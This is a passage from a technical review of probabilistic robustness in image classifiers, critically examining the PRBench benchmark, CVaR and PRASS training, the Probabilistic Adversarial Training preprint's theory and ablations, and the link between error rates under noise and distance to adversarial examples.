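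The equal weights have odd effects. Ordinary training gets the full score for its generalisation gap under PGD because its accuracy under PGD is zero on both the training and the test images. Applying the formula only to the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized image network, gives about 5.4 out of 7 for the best form of adversarial training, 5.0 for training on uniform noise, 4.4 for ordinary PGD training and 3.5 for AT-PR. AT-PR has the highest noise scores but comes last because it has the longest training time and the largest or nearly the largest gaps.

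### Does robustness to noise come free?

*PRBench* mainly tests whether ordinary adversarial training already gives enough robustness to noise. These are some of its ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. Every method that perturbs images used a training budget of 8/255. The noise columns show average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise.

| Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
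|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 99.27% | 93.24% | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |

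The last four rows list forms of adversarial training. TRADES and ALP add a penalty when the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues devised KL-PGD for the comparison. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, then trains on the perturbed image without adding a penalty.

All four score above 99% at the training budget and above 93% at nearly four times that budget, where training on uniform noise reaches only 70%. But neither noise training nor CVaR gives any protection against AutoAttack. Based on results like these, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise.

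AT-PR has the best noise scores in the table, but by small margins. At a budget of 0.03, it leads PGD training by 0.05 points. This lead could be due to chance, because each score is an average over about 8,500 images, and differences between images alone could shift it by as much as 0.06 points. The 0.6-point lead at a budget of 0.12 is more convincing. AT-PR also loses less clean accuracy than PGD training, but it does slightly worse under AutoAttack.

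AT-PR compares less favorably with KL-PGD, which has higher accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack and takes about a sixth of the time. KL-PGD's noise scores are at most 0.74 points lower. Since KL-PGD doesn't search for wide regions, most of AT-PR's advantage over PGD training may have little to do with the width of the regions it finds. However, the benchmark used five candidates per image instead of the ten used in the original test.

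### The images that the noise scores leave out

ALP has a higher noise score at 0.03 than the ordinary network, even though it misclassifies 26% of clean images and the ordinary network misclassifies only 5%. The score leaves out these mistakes because it is averaged only over the images that each network classifies correctly. These are 74% of the test images for ALP, probably the easier ones, and 95% for the ordinary network.

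Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the misclassified images. The code from Robey and colleagues had included them, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues called a potential inconsistency and changed. Their reason was that a model can be "robustly wrong", giving the same wrong answer with and without noise, and that this shouldn't count as robustness. That is a good reason to give the model no credit for such an image, but Robey and colleagues already gave none, because they compared every answer with the true label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also quoted another paper, which states that the robustness of a misclassified input "should be 0". A score of zero would keep the image in the average. Leaving it out removes the penalty for lost clean accuracy.

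Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy restores the penalty. The result slightly underestimates the share of all noisy test images that the network classifies correctly, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Training method | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.10 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
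| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At the training budget, the order is almost reversed. Training on uniform noise gives the best result, and the PGD-trained network scores nine points below even the ordinary one. PGD training overtakes uniform noise training only when the noise is between 2.5 and about 3 times as large as in training. The network trained on Gaussian noise is at least as accurate as the PGD-trained one at all four budgets, though AT-PR and KL-PGD do better than the Gaussian-trained network at a budget of 0.12.

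The benchmark's own score is the relevant one when an operator has already checked a model's answer on a clean image and wants to know whether noise will change it. If a camera supplies only noisy images, the share of all images matters instead, and adversarial training is then a poor choice unless the noise may be much stronger than expected.

Someone who already plans to train against attacks therefore gets robustness to noise with no extra training or loss of accuracy. For anyone else, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points on this network and takes ten times as long as ordinary training.

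### CVaR and PRASS

The benchmark's results for CVaR training differ greatly from the original results. The next table shows quantile accuracy over all CIFAR-10 test images at ρ = 1%, under uniform noise with a budget of 8/255. The benchmark's figures again include the correction for clean accuracy.

| Training method | Robey and colleagues | *PRBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 85.2% |
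| Noise augmentation | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |

The figures for adversarial training agree, but noise augmentation improves by ten points and rises from no better than ordinary training to first place. CVaR drops from first place to third. These changes support the suspicion that Robey and colleagues' noise baseline was too weak. CVaR also took twice as long as PGD training, although they had claimed that it needs considerably less compute.

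However, the retest may not have shown CVaR at its best. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.8% in the earlier test to 89.9% in the benchmark, while its accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0.7% to 41.8%. A smaller ρ produces this kind of change.

The accuracy under PGD overstates this network's robustness. Accuracy falls to 33.5% when PGD takes 20 steps, and to zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Adversarial examples exist for every test image, but PGD often fails to find them, probably because the network's gradients don't reliably point toward errors. The PGD-trained network's accuracy varies much less, from 50.9% under the weakest of the four attacks to 46.3% under the strongest.

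*PRASS* (2024) is a related method that replaces CVaR with the entropic value at risk. For a tolerance ρ, this is

$$\mathrm{EVaR} = \min_{t>0}\; \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{\,tL(\theta,x+\delta,y)}\big]}{\rho}\right)$$

EVaR is the tilted loss plus log(1/ρ)/t, minimised over t. It keeps the exponential weighting of the tilted loss, but the user chooses a share of perturbations ρ instead of t. EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same ρ. If 5% of perturbations have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, then at ρ = 10% CVaR is 1.55 and EVaR is about 2.67. According to Zhao, PRASS combines random sampling with adaptive stochastic search, which draws samples from an adjustable distribution and shifts that distribution towards the more useful samples. The benchmark puts PRASS in the same category as CVaR because the ideas are similar, but gives no separate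 results for it, so the CVaR figures are weak evidence of how well PRASS works.

### The gap between training and test images

On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap under uniform noise at 0.03 is 4.8 points for noise training, 3.9 for CVaR, 11.4 for PGD training and 11.7 for AT-PR. Under 20-step PGD, the gap is 25.0 points for PGD training and 27.4 for AT-PR. The claim that AT-PR has a "smaller trade-off in model generalization" is therefore correct if it refers to clean accuracy, but not if it refers to these gaps.

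The noise gaps can't be measured on the same basis as the noise scores, because PGD training scores 99.63% on test images and adding its gap of 11.4 points would give a training score of 111%. The figures make sense if the gaps count all images, including those the network gets wrong without noise. PGD training would then get about 83.5% of noisy test images and 94.9% of noisy training images right. Since 83.5% is almost the same as its clean accuracy, most of the gap must come from lower clean accuracy on new images, not from noise doing more damage there.

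Zhang, Wang and colleagues explained the gaps with a theory of stability, which bounds how much the trained network can change when one training example changes. The proofs require the gradient of the training objective to change gradually with θ. But the gradient of the maximum loss over perturbations can jump, because a tiny change in θ can make a different perturbation the worst one. These jumps add a term to their bound that grows with the number of training steps and doesn't disappear with more data. Averaging the loss over perturbations avoids the jumps, so the bound for noise training doesn't include this term.

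They state that CVaR avoids it too, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the loss is 1 + θδ, where θ is a scalar and δ is uniform between −1 and 1. The loss changes smoothly with θ for every δ. But CVaR is 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|, which has a sharp corner at θ = 0 for any ρ below 1, because the worst perturbations switch from negative to positive as θ increases past 0. The theory therefore supports a smaller gap for noise training but doesn't explain CVaR's gap.

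It also leaves some of the results for adversarial training unexplained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed PGD training's large gap under attack to the lack of a penalty for differences between the model's answers on clean and perturbed inputs. But KL-PGD also lacks that penalty, and its gap is only 14.6 points. As with Wang and colleagues' earlier theory, a large upper bound doesn't prove a large gap.

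### How far the conclusion carries

Adversarial training scores higher on the benchmark under all three kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise at 0.12, the PGD-trained network scores 91.5% and the network trained on Gaussian noise scores 70.5%. Over all test images, the PGD-trained network is ahead by 11 points at 0.12 but behind by five at 0.08. The type of noise affects the point at which adversarial training becomes the better choice, but the size of the noise matters more.

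Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise are also fairly similar tests, since each adds unstructured noise to an image. The changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, but a blur, a rotation or a change in lighting alters many pixels together, and those changes may not cancel out. Zhao lists two methods for measuring probabilistic robustness under changes such as rotation and translation, but the benchmark doesn't compare training methods under such changes.

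The trade-off also depends on the network. The largest vision transformer, which was pretrained on other images before CIFAR-10, gets 98.5% of clean images right after ordinary training and 87.9% after PGD training. Its noise score at 0.12 is 88.1% after ordinary training and 97.5% after PGD training. Over all test images, these scores work out to 86.7% and 85.6%, so the ordinary transformer does better even under the strongest uniform noise in the benchmark. But it gets every image wrong under AutoAttack, while the PGD-trained one gets 43.1% right.

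Scores this close to 100% are easier to compare as failure rates. At 0.03 on ResNet-18, noise changes a correct answer to a wrong one 2.36% of the time after ordinary training, 0.88% after uniform noise training and 0.37% after PGD training. Correct answers therefore fail more than twice as often after uniform noise training as after PGD training. This is an advantage for adversarial training, but its extra mistakes on clean images outweigh it in the total.

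The benchmark takes only 100 draws per image, so it can't measure small failure rates on individual images. Two networks could get the same score on an image even if P is 0.1% for one and one in a billion for the other. Adversarial training may have its largest advantage at these small probabilities, since it pushes decision boundaries further from the image than moderate noise requires. Multilevel splitting could test this by estimating P on the same images for both networks.

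## Sampling attacks from a distribution, and the training method built on it

PGD and AT-PR both search for one perturbation of each image to train on. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) instead defines a probability distribution over altered images and draws adversarial examples from it. In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir released the preprint *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, which builds a training method (PAT) on the same distribution. Their theory leads to ordinary noise augmentation, but the version they tested is much closer to adversarial training.

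### Closeness times error

The distribution comes from an older way of stating the attacker's problem. The attacker picks a wrong label y′ and looks for an altered image x′ with a low total cost:

$$E(x') = c_1\,D(x,x') + c_2\,L(\theta,x',y')$$

D measures the distance between x′ and the original image x. The loss L is low when the classifier gives x′ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between D and L.

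Zhang, Zhang and Wischik turned this cost into a probability by making the density of x′ proportional to $e^{-E(x')}$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the density has two factors:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; \underbrace{e^{-c_1 D(x,x')}}_{p_{\text{dis}}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e^{-c_2 L(\theta,x',y')}}_{p_{\text{vic}}}$$

The first factor is the distance distribution, which gives higher probability to images closer to the original. If D is the squared Euclidean distance, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on x, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2c₁) per pixel. The second factor is the victim distribution, which gives higher probability to images the classifier labels y′ and does not depend on the original image.

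Samples from the victim distribution show what a classifier has learned. For an ordinary MNIST network, they contain blurry hints of the target digit, while for an adversarially trained network, the digit is clearly visible. Attacks on the adversarially trained network therefore tend to leave a visible shadow of the target digit on the original image.

Langevin dynamics draws samples from the product. Each step moves the image slightly downhill on the cost and adds fresh Gaussian noise z:

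$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla E(x^{t}) + \sigma z^{t}\Big)$$

Here Π clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent, and the image would settle at a point of low cost. The noise keeps the image moving, and if σ is small and the run is long, the share of time it spends in any region approaches that region's probability. This requires the downhill step size to be half the square of the noise level. A larger step size with the same noise would keep the image close to the points of lowest cost.

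Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) took a probabilistic view of attacks before Zhang, Zhang and Wischik presented it as new. In *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, they sampled adversarial examples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Rice and colleagues later used to estimate the L^q norm. They used a uniform distribution over the norm ball instead of Gaussian noise. They argued that a varied set of adversarial examples tests a model more thoroughly than a single one, and generated 500 from one image as a demonstration. They also trained networks on such samples, using only a few sampling steps per update to save time, and reported more robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with other forms of adversarial training.

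### Attacks that preserve what an image shows

The 2023 paper's main contribution is replacing the Gaussian factor. A handwritten digit moved two pixels to the left is still the same digit, but many pixel values change a great deal, so a distance distribution based on pixel values treats the move as a large change.

For MNIST, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik trained a small generative model on rotated, shifted and distorted copies of a single image. The model assigns low energy to images that resemble the copies, and this energy replaces c₁D in the cost. For photographs, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on the original photograph. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attack estimates the finished picture, computes the classifier's gradient at that estimate, and shifts the step slightly towards misclassification.

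The MNIST test used 20 images of each digit and all nine wrong labels for each, or 1,800 attacks per method. The researchers tuned every method so that people still recognised the original digit in about 90% of the altered images. These are the success rates in per cent, with the attacks computed on the network in the first row and then tried on the others:

| Network under attack | PGD | Gaussian distance distribution | Learned distance distribution |
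|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, used to compute the attack | 25.3 | 30.2 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary, same architecture | 15.1 | 17.4 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 10.2 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 7.2 | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| Trained with Wong and Kolter's proof method | 10.7 | 12.3 | 39.2 |

The 100% figure is guaranteed, because the researchers discarded every sample that failed to fool the first network. They then kept the samples that a second classifier and the generative model scored as most like the original digit. The lower rows are better evidence, although the selection probably helped the attack there too. The last row doesn't contradict Wong and Kolter's proofs, which cover only changes within a pixel budget.

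On ImageNet, people saw an original photograph and its altered version for ten seconds and had to pick out the altered one. Guessing would make them wrong half the time. With c₂ = 5, they were wrong 31.2% of the time, and the attack fooled the network used to compute it 84.5% of the time. With c₂ = 20, these figures were 25.4% and 91.3%. An attack that recolours parts of the image fooled other networks more often, 66.2% of the time on average compared with 59.6%, but people were wrong about its images only 2.6% of the time.

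A developer who expects such attacks could train on samples from them. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik compared the resulting contest to rock-paper-scissors, since the attacker and the developer would each have to guess what the other had prepared for. They also warned that training on images far from the original data usually reduces accuracy. Fitting a generative model to every training image would also be slow, so PAT uses the Gaussian distance distribution instead.

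### A bound that reduces to Markov's inequality

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir first removed the target label, so that any error counts. The attack now raises the loss L on the true label y, which changes the sign in the victim distribution:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2}\;\times\; e^{\,c_2 L(\theta,x',y)}$$

An adversarial example has to be fairly likely under both factors. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir reasoned that training could make such examples harder to find by pushing the two distributions apart. They measured the separation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_dis/p_vic) over samples from p_dis. They then proved this bound on the probabilistic robustness under the noise distribution p_dis:

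$$1-P \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\log Z_{\text{vic}} - H(p_{\text{dis}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})}{\gamma}$$

Z_vic is the constant that makes the victim distribution's probabilities add up to 1. H is the entropy of the noise, which doesn't depend on the network. The denominator γ is the smallest value of c₂L over all images the network gets wrong.

The bound becomes much simpler if we work out the divergence. Since log p_vic = c₂L − log Z_vic,

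$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}}) = -H(p_{\text{dis}}) + \log Z_{\text{vic}} - c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]$$

Substituting this into the bound cancels both H and log Z_vic, which leaves only c₂ times the expected loss in the numerator. The denominator is also c₂ times something, namely the smallest loss m of any error, so c₂ cancels too:

$$P \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]}{m}$$

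This is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has average A, it can reach m on at most a fraction A/m of the draws. The result does not depend on a victim distribution or a divergence.

When the model makes an error, some other class scores at least as high as the true label. The true label's probability is then at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An expected loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of only about 86%. Guaranteeing 99% would require an expected loss below 0.007. If the expected loss is above 0.693, this bound gives no guarantee.

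The bound is loose because even correct predictions add to the loss when the network is less than fully confident. A network that gives the true label a probability of 90% under every perturbation is always correct, but its loss is 0.105, so the bound guarantees only 85% accuracy. In the earlier example, where 5% of perturbations have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, P is 5% but the bound allows up to 35%.

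Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe PAT as "theoretically guaranteed to improve PR" (probabilistic robustness). Lowering the expected loss improves the bound, but P can still rise. Suppose training changes the network in the example so that 10% of perturbations cause an error with a loss of 0.8, while the rest keep a loss of 0.1. The expected loss falls from 0.245 to 0.17, but the network makes twice as many errors.

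The preprint's abstract also describes KL(p_dis‖p_vic) − log Z_vic as a lower bound on probabilistic robustness by itself. By the algebra above, this quantity equals −H(p_dis) minus c₂ times the expected loss. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, −H is roughly 2,700, which can't be a lower bound on a probability. The theorem in the preprint's body is correct because it includes the missing terms.

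The cancellation also undermines an interpretation in an appendix, where Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir present −log Z_vic as a global regulariser that stops the network from moving its errors just outside the reach of the noise. The divergence contains the same term with the opposite sign. If the loss rises somewhere the noise almost never reaches, Z_vic and the divergence both change, but the objective stays the same.

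### Weights that undo the attack

Maximising the bound means minimising the expected loss under Gaussian noise, and this is noise augmentation. Instead of drawing the noise directly, PAT's derivation samples from p_adv and corrects for the difference with importance weights. Compared with the noise, p_adv contains an extra factor of $e^{c_2L}$, so sample i gets a weight proportional to $e^{-c_2L_i}$. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown constants:

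$$\hat w_i = \frac{e^{-c_2L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-c_2L_j}}$$

In the same example, with c₂ = 0.42 as in the experiments, sampling from p_adv instead of the noise raises the share of bad perturbations from 5% to about 15%. The weights then bring the bad perturbations' share of the total back to exactly 5%.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir state the general result in Theorem 5. As the number of samples per image grows, the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient of the loss under p_dis. This is the same gradient that noise augmentation uses, so with enough samples the weights remove the effect of the attack. They describe the weights as a penalty that stops training from concentrating on extreme adversarial examples.

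Importance sampling can still be worthwhile when rare perturbations contribute most of the average, because it finds more of them. But each sample in PAT takes 100 gradient steps on the image, and the same computation could draw a great many samples of Gaussian noise directly.

### The training loop

The algorithm that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir actually ran differs from this derivation. For each batch of 256 images, it works as follows:

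1. Replace each image with random static, by drawing every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 to every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of the cost $c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2 - c_2L(\theta,x',y)$ with respect to the pixels, with c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.42, and clip each component to between −1 and 1.
4. Move the image against this gradient with a step size of 0.3, clip the pixels to the valid range, and return to step 2 until there have been 100 rounds.
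5. Compute the loss $L_i$ on each finished image and give it a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta L_i}$, with β = 0.001.
6. Update the network to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, treating the weights as fixed.

The theory assumes many perturbations of one image, but the training loop draws only one perturbation per image, so the weights compare different images. With the theoretical exponent of 0.42, an image with a loss of 5 would get about an eighth of the weight of an image with a loss of 0.1, so training would put the least weight on the images that most need it. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call this "catastrophic weight collapse".

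An exact correction would also multiply each image's weight by the average of $e^{c_2L}$ over its noise, which is larger for vulnerable images. They considered this too hard to compute, so they reduced the exponent from 0.42 to 0.001. The image with a loss of 5 now gets 99.5% of the weight of the easy one. If every loss is at most 10, the weights in a batch differ by at most about 1%, so the loop is almost the same as unweighted training on the attacked images.

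Their Appendix C works out what this modified algorithm minimises if the sampling is exact and the batch is very large. With λ = c₂ − β, the limit is the gradient of the entropic risk:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[e^{\lambda L(\theta,x',y)}\big]$$

This is the tilted loss with t = λ = 0.419, plus a slight reweighting of the images, by at most 1% if no loss exceeds 10. Setting β = 0 would give unweighted training on samples from p_adv. For a single image, β = 0.42 would give noise augmentation, so β = 0.001 is about 0.2% of the way from unweighted training to noise augmentation.

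The entropic risk is never below the expected loss, so it also gives a valid bound on P, though a looser one. In the example, the entropic risk is 0.37, compared with an expected loss of 0.245, and it gives an upper bound of 53% on P.

### Langevin sampling with very little noise

Appendix C's result also requires the samples to come from p_adv, which the loop's settings make very unlikely. In Langevin dynamics, a noise level of 0.001 corresponds to a step size of 0.0000005, but PAT's step size is 0.3, which is 600,000 times as large. By the standard formula, this has roughly the same effect as multiplying both c₁ and c₂ by 600,000, which shrinks the product distribution to narrow peaks around its most probable images.

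The effect is clearest in the distance distribution. With c₁ = 0.3, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Limited to valid images, the Gaussian is nearly uniform, so a typical draw would look like static whatever the original image was. No classifier could be robust to such noise, so the bound would be useless. But if the loop ran on the distance term alone, the final images would differ from the original only by random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, less than half a level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

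The static from step 1 also disappears almost entirely over 100 rounds, because the distance term removes 18% of the remaining difference from the original in each round.

What remains is a search for the lowest cost. If it settles at an image where no pixel is at the edge of its range, the gradient of the cost is zero there, and the perturbation is

$$x'-x = \frac{c_2}{2c_1}\,\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y) = 0.7\,\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)$$

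PAT therefore behaves like adversarial training with a penalty on Euclidean distance instead of a hard limit on the perturbation. The perturbation is large where the loss is steep and small where it is flat, so a network can weaken the attack during training by flattening its loss. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from risk-based training, which minimises some statistic of the loss over random perturbations. PAT's theory is risk-based, but its algorithm fits the adversarial training category.

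### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir compared PAT with seven forms of adversarial training, including AT-PR, and with ordinary training. The baselines that search in several steps trained on perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results for WRN-50-2, a wide residual network. PGD used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The last three columns give probabilistic robustness at three noise scales.

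| Training method | Clean images | PGD | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.15 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.89% | 0.00% | 56.99% | 31.52% | 20.85% |
| PGD | 76.49% | 46.54% | 95.59% | 89.44% | 79.98% |
| CLP | 79.61% | 37.71% | 95.86% | 88.94% | 78.70% |
| TRADES | 74.03% | 44.38% | 94.72% | 88.48% | 79.89% |
| MART | 69.87% | 46.83% | 94.93% | 89.26% | 81.93% |
| AT-PR | 75.93% | 40.03% | 95.47% | 89.61% | 80.23% |
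| PAT | 78.26% | 31.94% | 95.98% | 90.96% | 82.19% |

CLP and MART are similar to ALP and TRADES but add different penalties to the training loss. MART's penalty is larger for images that the network misclassifies.

PAT has the highest noise score in every column. The same is true for ResNet-18 and for both networks on CIFAR-100, at all four noise scales in the preprint. The next table compares PAT with the best other method at the largest noise scale and under PGD.

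| Dataset and network | PAT, noise 0.2 | Best other, noise 0.2 | PAT, PGD | Best other, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.62% | 78.77% (CLP) | 32.53% | 51.30% (MART) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 82.19% | 81.93% (MART) | 31.94% | 46.83% (MART) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.78% | 56.24% (TRADES) | 17.50% | 26.88% (MART) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 67.12% | 66.51% (MART) | 17.26% | 24.67% (MART) |

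PAT leads by 0.3 to 3.5 points under noise but trails by 7 to 19 points under PGD. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the loss under PGD "a nominal decrease", which understates it. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, PAT is 0.26 points more accurate than MART under noise but 15 points less accurate under attack.

The noise scores are higher than the clean accuracies, so they probably leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise, as the scores in *PRBench* do. If so, multiplying them by clean accuracy estimates the share of all noisy images that each network classifies correctly. This helps PAT relative to MART, whose clean accuracy is low. At a noise scale of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, the result is 64.3% for PAT, 62.7% for CLP and 57.2% for MART. PAT also comes first at this scale in the other three settings. But at a scale of 0.1, CLP comes first in all four settings, 0.6 to 2.0 points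 ahead of PAT.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir drew 100 perturbations per image, but they don't state which kind of noise the scores refer to. The theory suggests Gaussian noise, with the scale as its standard deviation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is about 1.7 times as strong as uniform noise with a budget of 0.2, so the scores are hard to compare with *PRBench*'s. They also report no repeated training runs. Differences between test images alone could shift a score by up to about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, enough to explain both leads over MART.

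PAT is also slow. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took about seven minutes on an RTX 5090 graphics card, so the full 100 passes took nearly 12 hours.

### How much the weights contribute

To test the importance weights, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained a version of PAT without them. They also added the weights to adversarial training with PGD and with the single gradient-sign step. This table shows how many points the weights added to the noise score at a scale of 0.2:

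| Dataset and network | PAT's samples | PGD | Gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.81 | −1.06 | −3.46 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | +2.94 | +0.64 | +53.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −0.05 | +1.02 | −3.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | +3.14 | +3.22 | −1.38 |

PAT benefits most clearly from the weights in the bottom row, where removing them lowers its score from 67.12% to 63.98%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir conclude that the weights are "an essential requirement" for the best results. They also call the gains for PGD training consistent, although its score on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 fell at every noise scale.

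The weights seem unlikely to have caused this effect, because with β = 0.001 they change an image's influence on an update by less than 1% in almost all cases. Random variation between training runs, which can reach several points, is a more likely explanation. Neural-network training can amplify tiny differences, so a new random seed might have changed the scores just as much.

The 53-point gain supports this explanation. Training on a single gradient step is known to be unstable, and some networks learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Under PGD, the unweighted network classified 0% of images correctly and the weighted one 42.63%, so the first run seems to have collapsed while the second did not. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether the weights contributed to this difference. Until then, the ablation is better evidence of how much the scores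 vary than of what effect the weights have.

PAT's leads on ResNet-18 are larger and more convincing, but they don't depend on the weights either. Without the weights, PAT scores 79.81% on CIFAR-10 and 59.83% on CIFAR-100, still ahead of every baseline. Its lead may come from how it measures the size of a perturbation. PAT penalises Euclidean distance, whereas the baselines limit the largest change to any pixel. A linear classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise depends on the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary. The choice of measure would also help to explain PAT's weaker results under PGD, which uses the same per-pixel limit as the baselines. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget would be a simple test of this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include it.

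It also does not include noise augmentation, although the quantity to minimise in PAT's theory is the expected loss under noise. The *PRBench* results for Gaussian noise suggest that noise augmentation would be a strong baseline for PAT, and it requires no search.

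## From behaviour under noise to a worst-case certificate

A low success probability P doesn't rule out an attack, but it gives some information about the worst case. If the decision boundary is flat, P gives the exact distance to the nearest error. For other boundaries, P is only a rough guide to that distance, unless we replace the network's answer with a vote over its answers on many noisy copies of the input. The vote has a provable worst-case guarantee.

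### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose a clean image lies at distance m from a flat decision boundary, on the correct side. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel, but only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. Therefore

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-P)$$

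where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If P = 1%, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so the length of the noise is almost always close to σ√d, or about 55σ. The nearest error is therefore roughly 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. Reducing P to one in a million moves the nearest error only to 4.75σ. The spherical cap in Robey and colleagues' theory shows the same effect for uniform noise in a ball.

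Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this calculation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples shouldn't be surprising. A linear model that errs on 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1 has an error at distance 0.23 from the clean image, while the noisy images are about 5.54 away. If neural networks behave similarly, their errors under noise imply errors very close to the clean image.

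To test this, they found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. The networks included ordinary and noise-trained ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one for CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to 2.33σ, as predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

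PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. On one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 caused the network to misclassify the image as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to target any class found an error at 0.024, so the rate at which noise causes errors of one class can be a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

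### Which images the theorem covers

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If noise around an image causes an error with probability P below one half, at least half of the *noisy* images lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − P) of an error. For a given P, the errors are farthest from the noisy images when the boundary is flat.

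The theorem does not cover the clean image. Suppose a network were correct everywhere within distance 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond it. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy images would fall outside this sphere, so P would be about 1%. The typical noisy image would be about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 away from one. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right next to the clean image hardly changes P, but an attacker can use it.

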